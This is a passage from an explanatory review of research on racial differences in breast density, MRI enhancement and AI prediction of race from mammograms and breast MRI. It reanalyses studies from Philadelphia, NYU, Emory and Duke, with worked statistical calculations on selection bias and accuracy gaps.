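Adjusting for density widened the gap because radiologists gave higher BPE grades to women with denser breasts, and fewer of the Black women had dense breasts. Computed BPE did not differ significantly between density categories in the *Cancer* paper. Watt and colleagues also found that radiologists' BPE grades rose with the amount of FGT, but FGT volume explained less than 1% of the variation in the share of FGT that enhanced.

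A likely reason is that radiologists respond to the total amount of bright tissue. If two women's FGT brightens by 20%, but one has twice as much FGT, her scan contains twice as much bright tissue and may receive a higher grade. The computed measures avoid this effect because they are relative to each woman's own FGT.

Both papers come from the research in Mahmoud's doctoral thesis (2025), *Examining Background Parenchymal Enhancement as a Novel Biomarker for Breast Cancer Risk*, and probably include many of the same women, so they are not independent confirmations. Together they make it less likely that the result comes only from radiologists' grading or only from the software, but anything unusual about how these hospitals choose women for MRI would affect both.

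RSNA quotes the epidemiologist Anne Marie McCarthy, a co-author of both papers, as suggesting that BPE captures hormonal or metabolic factors, such as oestrogen exposure, that density represents poorly. Neither paper compared hormone levels in the two groups. Michael Fuchsjäger, a radiologist who co-wrote an editorial on the *Radiology* paper, advised that "caution is needed before escalating surveillance based on BPE alone".

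### The opposite result in New York

A series of 2,092 breast cancer patients at New York University (NYU) conflicts with the Philadelphia findings. Jennifer Montes, a doctor at NYU Langone Medical Center, told Targeted Oncology that African American patients had lower breast density, less FGT, lower BPE and higher BMI than White patients. Asian American patients had the opposite pattern. Montes gave only the direction of each difference, so the size of the conflict is unknown.

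Montes argued that the database largely removed the usual confounders, because most patients had a college education, health insurance, an income above the poverty line and a recent mammogram or breast examination. Unequal access to care is therefore a less likely explanation, but the groups could still differ in weight and in the cancers they had. OncLive, which also interviewed Montes, reports that African American patients more often had triple-negative tumours, which lack the three receptors that guide most drug treatment.

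Higher weight would explain lower density, but probably not lower BPE. Gillman, Chun and colleagues studied 187 women with newly diagnosed breast cancer, apparently from the same database, in *The Relationship of Obesity, Mammographic Breast Density, and Magnetic Resonance Imaging Features* (2014). Women with higher BMI had lower density and less FGT but higher BPE, independently of age and menopausal status. The African American patients' higher BMI should therefore have raised their BPE.

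Age is not a convincing explanation either. The NYU patients had a median age of 59, about ten years older than the women in Philadelphia, so BPE was probably lower in all groups. Age could reverse the order of the groups only if the African American patients were considerably older than the White patients, but Black women tend to be diagnosed younger than White women. In the Philadelphia regression, cancelling the 1.51 points would take a group that was seven years older and had 30 more postmenopausal women per 100.

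The way BPE is graded may explain part of the conflict. If the NYU grades came from radiologists, who tend to give lower BPE grades when there is less FGT, the African American patients could have received lower grades even if their FGT brightened just as much. In the *Cancer* paper, by contrast, the Black and White women had nearly the same FGT volume. Adjusting the NYU grades for density or FGT would reduce this effect but probably not remove the conflict, because the Philadelphia percentages were slightly higher in Black women even before adjustment.

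The selection of cancer patients for MRI could also produce lower density among Black patients. Surgeons use MRI before an operation to see how far a cancer extends, particularly in women with dense breasts (Ginzberg, Grady and colleagues, 2024). In that study of 1,410 patients, Black women were 46% less likely than White women to have this scan, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gap also existed among women with dense breasts.

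Suppose half of Black patients and half of White patients have dense breasts, and surgeons order MRI for 30% of the patients in each group who don't. If they order it for 60% of White patients with dense breasts but only 35% of Black patients with dense breasts, 67% of the scanned White patients and 54% of the scanned Black patients will have dense breasts. The scans would then show a 13-point racial difference in density that does not exist among the patients as a whole. These rates are invented, and Ginzberg and colleagues studied different patients from those in the NYU series, but unequal referral of this kind would bias any comparison of scanned cancer patients.

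### Who gets a breast MRI

Only 1% to 5% of American women who have breast imaging also have an MRI, according to Carey. Apart from cancer patients, most of those who have an MRI are women whom doctors consider at high risk. Maini, Gilotra and colleagues (2026) report in *Screening Breast MRI and Genetic Testing Utilization in High-risk Population* that the ACR recommends screening MRI for women with a lifetime risk above roughly 20% to 25%, women who have certain inherited mutations or relatives with them, and women who had radiation to the chest when young.

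Few women get a screening MRI, even among those at high risk. In a 2023 national survey, Maini and colleagues found that 7.9% of women with a parent, sibling or child diagnosed with breast cancer by age 50 had ever had one. Black women's adjusted odds of having had one were 0.79 times those of White women, but only 68 women in the sample had been scanned, so the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.30 to 2.10). Black women were clearly less likely to have discussed genetic testing with a doctor (odds ratio 0.43), and a positive test is one way to qualify for MRI.

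Risk calculators narrow the group further. Mahmoud and colleagues examined insurance eligibility among women having screening mammograms at the University of Pennsylvania. The calculator put 6.4% of the White women but only 0.7% of the Black women above a 20% lifetime risk. Black women accounted for 56% of those mammograms but 16% of the women in the *Radiology* paper. The two samples cover somewhat different clinics, so referral may not explain the whole difference.

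The women who had MRI were much more likely to have dense breasts than those who had ordinary screening. About 21% of Black women and 41% of White women in the hospital's screening data had dense breasts, compared with 57% and 77% in the *Cancer* paper. The FGT volumes of 202 and 194 cm³ therefore come from a group with unusually dense breasts. Among all women, the gap between the two averages could be larger or reversed.

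Selection could also create a difference in BPE. If doctors or risk calculators underestimate Black women's risk, they may need a stronger family history or a more worrying symptom to get an MRI. The scanned Black women would then be at higher risk than the scanned White women, and women at higher risk tend to have higher BPE.

Cancer detection at the University of Pennsylvania is consistent with this explanation. AuntMinnie reports an analysis of 38,063 breast MRI examinations there from 2014 to 2025, in which high-risk screening found cancer in 2.7% of Black women's examinations and 1.4% of White women's. In the *Cancer* paper, 28% of the Black women's scans were diagnostic, meaning doctors ordered them to investigate a possible problem, compared with 11% of the White women's. BPE was much the same in diagnostic and screening scans, so the type of scan does not explain the racial difference,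 but women who had the same type of scan could still have very different risks.

A study could avoid most of this bias by offering MRI to a random sample of women who come for ordinary mammograms, whatever their density or calculated risk.

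## Predicting race from mammograms at Emory

In the Philadelphia MRI scans, breast size separated Black and White women better than the amount of FGT did, but the groups overlapped a great deal. A neural network that takes a whole mammogram as input can combine many such cues. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested how well such a network predicts a patient's self-reported race.

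The team used 86,669 mammogram images from 27,160 patients at Emory University in Atlanta, all of them either Black (50.4%) or White (49.6%). They trained the network on 60% of the patients, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the rest. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes the set-up. The network had already been trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs, and the team shrank each mammogram to 256 × 256 pixels. They averaged the predictions for all the images in an examination to get a single prediction.

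The AUC for predicting race was 0.78 for single images (95% confidence interval 0.773 to 0.786) and 0.81 for whole examinations (0.794 to 0.818). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 means the model would classify about 73% of patients correctly.

These figures come from the journal version. The 2021 preprint gives higher figures, but they are inconsistent. Its overview of the experiments and its supplement give 0.82 per image and 0.84 per examination, while a results table gives 0.87 and 0.91. The text also uses 0.91. The journal figures are the best estimate for this experiment because they are the most recent and the only ones with confidence intervals.

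The journal abstract incorrectly lists mammography among the results that held up under external validation, because the test patients came from the same Emory dataset as the training patients.

### How much a density grade reveals

To see whether density explains the result, Gichoya and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts race from the radiologist's density grade alone. Its AUC was 0.54. Adding age raised it to 0.61. The abstract wrongly gives 0.61 as the figure for density alone. Both are far below the network's 0.81, and they concluded that density and age do not account for most of its performance.

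An AUC of 0.54 may seem too low, since density grades clearly differed between the groups. By the preprint's counts, radiologists graded 51% of White patients' images and 41% of Black patients' images as dense. But a difference of this size between groups gives little information about an individual, as a calculation with the St. Louis grades from Moore and colleagues shows. Pick one White and one African American woman at random. Guessing that the woman with the denser breasts is White, and tossing a coin when the grades are equal, succeeds with probability

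AUC = P(White woman has the higher grade) + ½ × P(same grade).

The White woman has the higher grade if she is in B and the other woman in A, if she is in C and the other in A or B, or if she is in D and the other in A, B or C:

0.527 × 0.173 + 0.319 × (0.173 + 0.578) + 0.050 × (0.173 + 0.578 + 0.220) ≈ 0.38.

The two women have the same grade with probability

0.103 × 0.173 + 0.527 × 0.578 + 0.319 × 0.220 + 0.050 × 0.029 ≈ 0.39.

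The AUC is therefore about 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.56 for the Emory images and 0.55 for Black and White women in the BCSC. It gives 0.62 for Asian and White women in the BCSC, so density would be a somewhat better clue to race in a dataset that included Asian women.

In a St. Louis sample with equal numbers of White and African American women, guessing "White" for every woman with dense breasts and "African American" for every other woman would be right 56% of the time. Even extremely dense breasts, the rarest grade, raise the probability that a woman is White only from 50% to 63%.

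### What a four-level grade leaves out

The regression rules out the density grade as the main explanation. In a more direct test in the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues calculated the AUC separately within each grade. It was 0.81 for almost entirely fatty breasts, 0.84 for both middle grades and 0.76 for extremely dense breasts, compared with 0.84 overall in that version. If the network had relied mainly on the grade, its AUC within each grade would have been nearly 0.5. The lower AUC for extremely dense breasts could be noise, because the test set had only about 1,100 such images. Women in this category may also tend to be thin whatever their race, which would leave less difference in breast size to detect.

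Neither test rules out tissue as an explanation, because a mammogram shows much more than a density grade. Two women in category C can differ in percent density, dense area, breast size and the texture of their fibroglandular tissue.

Breast size alone could be a better clue than density. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each group, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then

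AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The breast volumes that Mahmoud and colleagues measured on MRI give

(3,060 − 2,034) ÷ √(1,632² + 1,125²) = 1,026 ÷ 1,982 ≈ 0.52,

and Φ(0.52) is about 0.70. The bell curve is only an approximation, since it would give about 3% of the women a negative breast volume. A log-normal curve, which has no negative values, gives 0.72. Doctors had chosen these women for MRI, and a mammogram shows the area of a flattened breast rather than its volume, so the Emory figure could be higher or lower.

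Gichoya and colleagues tested whether BMI predicts race, but not whether breast size does. Among chest X-ray patients at Stanford, BMI predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. That result does not apply to women having mammograms. In St. Louis, the means and standard deviations of BMI in the two groups imply an AUC of about 0.65.

A later study shows that mammograms contain more information about race than the first Emory network extracted. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish Black from White patients using mammograms from four Emory hospital sites. It was right 86.7% of the time, with an AUC of 0.95.

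The table compares these results for Black and White women. The figures for density with age and for whole mammograms come from trained models, and the others are calculations from published distributions.

| Information used to predict race | Women | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FGT volume on MRI | Philadelphia, MRI patients | 0.52 |
| Density grade | BCSC | 0.55 |
| Density grade | Emory | 0.56 |
| Density grade | St. Louis | 0.58 |
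| Density grade and age | Emory | 0.61 |
| Density grade | Philadelphia, MRI patients | 0.62 |
| BMI | St. Louis | 0.65 |
| Breast volume on MRI | Philadelphia, MRI patients | 0.70 |
| Whole mammogram (Gichoya and colleagues) | Emory | 0.81 |
| Whole mammogram (Khara and colleagues) | Emory | 0.95 |

Several modest cues can combine into a strong one. Three independent cues that follow bell curves, each as informative as breast volume, would together reach an AUC of about 0.81, and ten would reach 0.95. Ten independent cues are hard to find among the usual measurements, because percent density, dense volume and compressed breast thickness all vary with breast size. Size and density could therefore account for much of the 0.81, but probably not for the 0.95.

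Fine detail may account for some of the rest. Khara and colleagues used images of 512 × 384 pixels, which have three times as many pixels as those in the earlier study. They also used a different network and trained it for longer, so the sharper images may not be the reason for the better result. On chest X-rays, however, Banerjee and colleagues varied only the resolution, and the AUC for identifying Black patients rose from 0.92 at 80 × 80 pixels to 0.98 at 512 × 512.

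Calcified arteries, which appear as bright lines on a mammogram, are another candidate. Medical Xpress' *Age, race impact AI performance on digital mammograms, study finds* (2024) shows the mammogram of a 59-year-old Black patient in which a commercial program marked calcified arteries as suspicious, but one image is not evidence that such calcifications are more common in either group.

The preprint also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Four radiologists and other team members reviewed a sample of the mammogram maps and found no pattern that could explain the race predictions. These maps are poor at finding a cue like breast size or overall brightness, which has no single location. The team also tried to locate the signal by blurring images, filtering them or cutting them into patches, but did all of these tests on chest X-rays.

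### Scanners and exposure settings

A network could also predict race from traces the equipment leaves in the images, if Black and White patients tend to go to different clinics. However, Gichoya and colleagues report that race prediction remained good when they trained on mammograms from a single type of machine or a single hospital. The kind of image is also a weak predictor of race. In the data used by Khara and colleagues, 50% of Black patients' examinations and 47% of White patients' included a synthetic mammogram, so predicting race from that alone gives an AUC of only 0.52.

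Exposure settings are harder to rule out, because they vary between patients on the same machine. Most research on them concerns chest X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that these settings affect race prediction, and that reducing their influence also reduced AI's tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites the patient's position as a major contributor. It also cites Burns and colleagues, who predicted race using only the number of pixels at each brightness level, with all shapes removed. *RadDiff* (2026), which used AI to describe in words how the X-rays of White and Asian patients differ, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors.

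Position is unlikely to matter as much in mammography, where screening uses the same two standard views for nearly every woman, but exposure might. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 screening examinations and found that seven settings and measurements were associated with differences of up to 10% in the sensitivity of cancer-detection models and up to 5% in their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom a model correctly clears. An increase of one standard deviation in X-ray exposure lowered the specificity of a combined AI model by 4.5% but had no detectable effect on radiologists. The study did not test race prediction, but it shows that exposure differences can affect AI models without detectably affecting radiologists' accuracy.

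Exposure also depends on the breast. A thicker breast needs more X-rays, and a larger one may need a larger compression paddle. If one group has larger breasts on average, its images will differ in exposure even on the same machine. Training on images from one type of machine removes differences between scanners, but not this difference in exposure.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks trained to predict race from heart MRI scans relied mainly on regions outside the heart. When the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell almost to chance. To find what networks use to predict race from mammograms, a similar study could train one network on breast outlines alone, another on images scaled to make every breast the same size, and a third on small patches from inside the breast. The likely explanation would be size and shape if the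 outline network were nearly as accurate as one trained on full images, or texture or exposure if the patch network were. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

### Detecting race and using it

The fact that researchers can train a network to predict race does not show that a network trained to find cancer uses race. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that their work "did not establish new disparities in AI model performance by race", yet they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. That claim combines their experiments with earlier studies of unequal performance, but neither shows that the ability to detect race caused the inequality.

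The preprint comes closer to testing this. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.86, so the features contained considerable information about race. But a network's features also contain much information that its final decision doesn't use. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites research in which disease-detection networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs, which had no medical task to use it for.

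Khara and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of the experiment on mammograms. They trained three networks to grade density, using only Black patients, only White patients, or both, then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUCs were between 0.79 and 0.83, and training on both groups did not increase them. Telling the groups apart could not help a network grade density if it was trained on only one group, so the race information in its features must be a by-product of describing breasts in general. Those features predicted race about as well as the network that Gichoya and colleagues had trained specifically for that task.

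The result for density grading may not apply to cancer detection. Race helps little in grading density if the image already shows the tissue, but it could help a cancer detector much more if cancer was more common in one racial group in the training data.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured use more directly, on 230,697 chest X-rays. For each of six networks and ten findings, such as pneumonia, they took these steps:

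1. Train a simple classifier to detect the finding from the network's features.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts each feature from the patient's race.
3. Subtract the predicted part from each feature.
4. Retrain the classifier on what is left and see how far its AUC falls.

The original features predicted race with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race information lowered the AUC for findings by only 0.0015. They predicted heart failure less well (0.77), yet removing that information lowered the AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much. So how easily an attribute can be detected is a poor guide to how much a classifier depends on it.

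How much a network depended on race did not explain its unequal performance across racial groups either. The AUC differed by 0.069 on average between the best- and worst-served groups. The network that depended least on race had one of the largest gaps, and one of the two that depended most on it had the smallest gap.

However, the subtraction removes only linear traces of race, and a more flexible classifier could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. The team repeated the removal for five attributes with a non-linear method, and race and sex again mattered least. They also used frozen networks with simple classifiers on top, and a network trained in every layer to find disease might use race more.

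Other chest X-ray studies, however, offer some evidence that models do use race. According to MIT News (2024), researchers found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups, and suggested that the models take demographic shortcuts. In *Drop the shortcuts*, training on artificially altered images made race harder to detect and reduced the disparity in error rates between racial groups by 5.45%. This evidence isn't conclusive. Altering the training images can also make a model less sensitive to differences in scanners and exposure, which could narrow the gap by itself.

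How accurately a model can predict race from a mammogram still affects the risk. Jones and Glocker found no significant harm from wrong labels when the AUC was below 0.9. The first Emory result, 0.81, is below that threshold, and the later one, 0.95, is above it. The threshold may not hold for breast images, but the later result makes the danger harder to dismiss.

### An experiment that would show use

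To test whether a cancer detector uses race, researchers could train it once on each of two sets of mammograms that differ only in how the cancers are divided between Black and White women. Both sets would contain the same numbers of Black women, White women and cancers, but two thirds of the cancers would be in Black women in one set and in White women in the other. Within each set, the researchers would match women with and without cancer on age, density, breast size and scanner, so that none of these could stand in for race.

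Both detectors would then score the same new mammograms. If neither uses race, a woman should get about the same score from both. If both recognise race perfectly and make full use of it, the detector trained on the first set would give a Black woman about twice the odds of cancer that the other gives her, and a White woman about half. Partial use would produce a smaller difference. Scores also vary by chance between training runs, so the researchers would have to repeat each run several times to measure that variation.

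The experiment would show whether a detector learns to use race when race is strongly linked to cancer in its training data. That link may be much weaker in a commercial model's training data, so the developer would need to repeat the test with the actual imbalance in that data.

Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model misclassified all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the images, because they cannot see race in them. A hospital that records race could still detect the problem by comparing missed cancers and false alarms between racial groups, even without knowing which feature of the images caused it.

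## Predicting race and tumour type from MRI features at Duke

Huti and colleagues ran a simpler version of this kind of experiment on breast MRI. They trained models on racially skewed sets of patients and compared the models' accuracy in Black and White women. They expected the two groups' data to differ because earlier studies, including those by Moore and McCarthy, had found racial differences in breast density, and others had found them in tumour biology.

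Their models used radiomics features, which are numbers, such as volume, texture and enhancement, computed from an image by fixed formulas. Unlike neural networks, which learn from the images what to look for, these models relied on features that training doesn't change. The team wanted to know whether this makes such features less open to racial bias.

### The patients, the features and the model

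The scans come from a public collection that Saha, Harowicz and colleagues assembled at Duke University in North Carolina (*A machine learning approach to radiogenomics of breast cancer*, 2018). It covers 922 women with invasive breast cancer who had an MRI before surgery between 2000 and 2014. The team excluded women with earlier breast surgery, a previous breast cancer or drug treatment before the scan. According to Duke University's *breast cancer mri dataset*, race comes from the cancer clinic's notes.

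A radiologist drew a box around each tumour, and software found the tumour's outline inside it. The software also outlined the breast and the FGT, removed any tumour from the FGT outline, and calculated 529 features. Huti and colleagues sorted these into whole-breast, FGT and tumour features, but the categories overlap. Breast and FGT volume count as both whole-breast and FGT features. Some measures of enhancement count as both FGT and tumour features, so a result for "FGT only" doesn't reflect normal tissue alone.

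The team kept the 651 White and 203 Black patients and trained models to tell Luminal A tumours from all others. Luminal A tumours have receptors for oestrogen, progesterone or both, but test negative for the growth-factor receptor HER2. Doctors normally use a biopsy to identify the tumour type, which guides treatment, so a reliable prediction from MRI could spare some women the biopsy.

Each model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether FGT volume is above a certain value. During training, the program looks for the question that best separates the two kinds of tumour. One way to score the separation is Gini impurity, which for a branch where a share q of tumours are Luminal A is

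Gini impurity = 2q(1 − q).

It is 0.5 when half the tumours are Luminal A and 0 when all are of one kind. Each tree is normally trained on a random sample of patients, with a random selection of features available at each question, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest then combines their predictions.

Huti and colleagues tried 32 settings, with 50 to 250 trees, maximum depths of 10 to 45 questions, and two ways of scoring a split. They tested each setting five times, each time training on four fifths of the training patients and checking the result on the remaining fifth. They then trained the final model on all the training patients, using the best setting.

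### Race from MRI features

To test whether the features reveal race, the team trained forests on 100 White and 100 Black patients and tested them on another 100 of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Features used | All 200 test patients | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 529 | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Whole breast | 62% | 70% | 57% |
| FGT | 61% | 65% | 60% |
| Tumour | 62% | 62% | 66% |

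The published figures contain a small error. When the two groups are equal in size, overall accuracy must be the average of the two group figures, but the overall figure of 63% is lower than both group figures, 64% and 66%. In every row, the overall figure is 1.5 to 2 points below the average, which is too much for rounding to explain.

Chance matters more than this discrepancy. The 95% confidence interval for the overall result with all features is

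0.63 ± 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 200) = 0.63 ± 0.07,

or about 56% to 70%. For FGT features, it is about 54% to 68%. The features therefore do contain a race-identifiable signal, but the experiment can't show which category contains the most.

The signal is also weak. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 63% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68. Breast volume alone had an AUC of about 0.70 in the Philadelphia MRI patients, which would allow a correct guess about 64% of the time. So all 529 features predicted race no better at Duke than a single measurement would have in Philadelphia. However, a forest trained on only 200 patients can easily fit chance patterns, and a larger training set would probably have given a better result. The networks at Emory were trained on many thousands of patients.

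The MRI features may predict race partly through differences in the tumours rather than in normal tissue. Luminal A tumours made up 68% of the White patients' cancers and 53% of the Black patients'. In a test with equal numbers of Black and White patients, guessing "White" for every Luminal A tumour and "Black" for every other would be right 58% of the time. MRI features don't identify tumour type reliably, so tumour type can explain only a small part of the result. Huti and colleagues did not match the two groups on tumour type, which would have removed this effect.

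Scanner differences probably explain little, because GE machines scanned similar shares of the White patients (69%) and the Black patients (66%), and Siemens machines scanned the rest. But scanner differences could have hidden a racial difference in tissue. *Effects of MRI scanner parameters on breast cancer radiomics* (2017) tested the same 529 features in 272 patients and found that manufacturer, magnetic field strength and slice thickness affected 69% of FGT features on average, compared with 20% of tumour features.

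### Tumour type after training on one race

For the second experiment, the team split the patients into 426 for training (325 White and 101 Black) and 428 for testing (326 White and 102 Black). They trained one forest on all the training patients, one on only the White patients and one on only the Black patients, then tested all three on the full test group. The gap in the table is accuracy in White patients minus accuracy in Black patients.

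| Features used | Trained on | All test patients | White patients | Black patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 529 | Both groups | 65% | 68% | 57% | 11 |
| All 529 | White only | 65% | 67% | 58% | 9 |
| All 529 | Black only | 60% | 60% | 59% | 1 |
| FGT | Both groups | 67% | 68% | 62% | 6 |
| FGT | White only | 64% | 67% | 56% | 11 |
| FGT | Black only | 61% | 60% | 62% | −2 |

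Averaged over all four feature sets, including whole-breast and tumour features, the accuracy gap between White and Black patients was 6.25 points after training on both groups and 9 points after training on White patients only. After training on Black patients only, accuracy was 3.5 points higher in Black patients. Huti and colleagues concluded that the models "seem to exhibit biased behaviour" when the training data are racially unbalanced.

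### How tumour frequency distorts accuracy

Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the model gives the right answer, and it depends on how common each answer is. Let p be the share of tumours that are Luminal A. Sensitivity is the share of Luminal A tumours that the model recognises, and specificity is the share of other tumours that it correctly calls "other". Then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

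Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.40 in both racial groups. Its accuracy would be

White patients: 0.68 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.40 ≈ 67%

Black patients: 0.53 × 0.80 + 0.47 × 0.40 ≈ 61%

A model that recognises each kind of tumour equally well in both groups would therefore show a gap of 6 points, almost exactly the average gap Huti and colleagues found after training on both groups.

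Subtracting one equation from the other gives the general rule for such a model:

gap ≈ 0.15 × (sensitivity − specificity).

The more often a model predicts "Luminal A", the larger its accuracy gap between White and Black patients. A program that predicted Luminal A for every patient, without using the scan, would be right for 68% of White patients and 53% of Black patients. This 15-point gap would be larger than any in the study. The program would be right for 64% of all test patients, compared with 67% for the best forests. None of the twelve forests scored above 68% in White patients.

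*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives an example of the same problem, in which a useful classifier and one that always gives the more common answer are both 97% accurate. It recommends publishing the score that guessing would achieve, and notes that this score is always 0.5 for AUC and, with two classes, for balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). *Metrics reloaded* (2022) lists balanced accuracy among the measures that don't depend on how common a disease is. The program that always answers "Luminal A" would have a balanced accuracy of 50% in both groups and show no gap.

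Tumour frequency could also explain why the gap changed direction with the training set. About two thirds of the White patients' tumours are Luminal A, so a forest trained on them tends to predict that type. A forest trained on Black patients is less likely to favour either answer, because their tumours are split almost evenly. The gap would therefore shrink after training on Black patients even if race made no difference to how breasts and tumours look on MRI.

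Huti and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving the rarer kind of tumour more weight in training. This often works only partly in a forest of deep trees, because many final branches contain a single kind of tumour, and reweighting the patients in such a branch doesn't change its prediction.

To see whether tumour frequency is a sufficient explanation, one can assume that each forest had the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and calculate which values would produce the published accuracies.

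| Features used | Trained on | Sensitivity needed | Specificity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 529 | Both groups | 91% | 19% |
| All 529 | White only | 86% | 27% |
| All 529 | Black only | 62% | 56% |
| FGT | Both groups | 81% | 41% |
| FGT | White only | 90% | 18% |
| FGT | Black only | 56% | 69% |

These values are rough, since a one-point change in the gap changes the difference between sensitivity and specificity by about 7 points. But all six pairs are possible and follow the expected pattern. The forests trained on mostly or only White patients are strongly biased towards predicting "Luminal A", while those trained on Black patients are not.

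One result outside the table does not fit this explanation well. With whole-breast features, the forest trained on Black patients was right for 51% of White patients and 61% of Black patients. For the explanation to hold, the forest would need a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 96%, which is hard to believe for a model trained on an almost even mix of tumours. Chance or a real racial difference must explain at least part of the gap.

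The calculation shows that most of the published gaps could arise without any racial difference in sensitivity or specificity, but it doesn't prove that they did. Other combinations of sensitivity and specificity, including some that are clearly worse for Black patients, would give the same accuracies. Reporting both measures by race would settle the question, but the paper does not do so.

Even those figures would not isolate the effect of tissue, because "not Luminal A" covers three kinds of tumour. By Saha and colleagues' counts, triple-negative cancers made up 62% of this class among Black patients and 47% among White patients. Luminal B cancers, which differ from Luminal A only in being HER2-positive, made up 22% and 36%. The MRI features predicted HER2 status no better than chance (AUC 0.500), so Luminal B tumours are probably easier to mistake for Luminal A. Specificity could therefore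 be higher in Black patients because fewer of their tumours in this class were Luminal B.

Jones and colleagues note that resampling the training data can help when groups differ in how often a disease occurs. Density matters mainly because it could make the same tumour look different. Raw accuracy is not enough to distinguish a difference in how often disease occurs from a difference in how it looks.

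### Few Black patients and unequal training sets

The test set had 102 Black patients, so each counts for about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 22 points for the 11-point gap with all features, and about −5 to 17 points for the 6-point gap with FGT features. Only two of the study's twelve gaps, both of 11 points, are statistically significant, and only barely. That is weak evidence when twelve comparisons were made.

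Averaged over the four feature sets, accuracy in the same Black test patients was 57% when the forest was trained on White patients and 61% when it was trained on Black patients. Accuracy in the same White test patients was 66% after training on White patients and fell to 57% after training on Black patients. However, the White training set was more than three times as large as the Black one, and a forest trained on fewer examples usually performs worse, so much of the fall in White patients could be due to the smaller training set.

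The forests did slightly better in Black patients when trained on 101 Black patients than when trained on 325 White patients. Training set size can't explain this improvement, because the smaller set gave the better result. This is the best sign in the study that the match between training and test patients matters. But the improvement amounts to about four patients, and a weaker tendency to predict "Luminal A" would also help in Black patients, for whom that prediction is less often right.

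The team could have made the groups equal in size by randomly drawing 101 White patients with the same share of Luminal A tumours as the Black patients. Repeating the draw many times would also have shown how much accuracy varies with the choice of patients.

A study of brain MRI makes racial bias of this kind plausible, although it provides no evidence about breast tissue. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) used the same two-step design with neural networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The networks could identify race, and training them on racially unbalanced data produced bias.

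### Other differences between the groups

Huti and colleagues checked ten patient characteristics for differences that might explain the gaps. Three differed significantly:

- Median age at diagnosis was 53.3 years for White patients and 50.5 for Black patients.
- The tumour had oestrogen receptors in 78% of White patients and 61% of Black patients.
- Chemotherapy before surgery was part of treatment for 28% of White patients and 47% of Black patients.

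Oestrogen-receptor status is part of the definition of Luminal A, so it is not really a separate confounder. The difference in receptor status is mostly another way of saying that fewer Black patients had this type. Adjusting for receptor status would partly adjust for the tumour type the model is meant to predict.

Chemotherapy can't have changed the scans, because Saha and colleagues excluded women who had treatment before their MRI. But it may still be a marker for other differences, because doctors often give chemotherapy before surgery when tumours are larger or more aggressive, and such tumours could be easier or harder to classify. The list of characteristics does not include tumour size or stage, although the Duke data do.

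The age difference could affect tissue directly, since younger women tend to have denser breasts. But the difference is less than three years, and similar shares of women were past menopause (56% and 52%).

The team does not attribute the bias to density or any other single cause. It leaves open whether radiomics features reduce bias compared with neural networks, because it did not train a network on the same scans. It warns that tumour type may be harder to predict in one group than in another, in which case equal accuracy may not be achievable. It adds that any correction should improve results for the worse-served group without lowering them for the other.

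### The earlier Duke study

Saha and colleagues had already compared model performance by race when they published the data. They trained a random forest on half of the 922 patients to recognise Luminal A tumours and tested it on the other half. Its AUC was 0.697 overall, 0.708 in 322 White patients (95% confidence interval 0.648 to 0.769) and 0.646 in 129 patients of other races (0.550 to 0.741). About four in five non-White patients in the collection were Black.

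The team saw no major differences by race in most of its eight prediction tasks. The AUC was higher in White patients for five tasks and higher in other patients for three. Huti and colleagues report this as no statistically significant difference, but the team's paper does not describe a formal test by race. The published intervals imply a difference in AUC of 0.06 for Luminal A, with a confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.18. The study therefore does not show a gap, but it cannot rule out a fairly large one.

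Huti and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from those of the earlier study. The earlier study did not skew its training data on purpose, it compared White patients with all other patients as one group, and it selected the most useful features before training, which may have removed some that carried information about race.

The two studies probably also disagree because they used different measures. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not change merely because one kind of tumour is more common. The results would differ in this way if the models ranked patients about equally well in both groups and the accuracy gap came from differences in tumour frequency.

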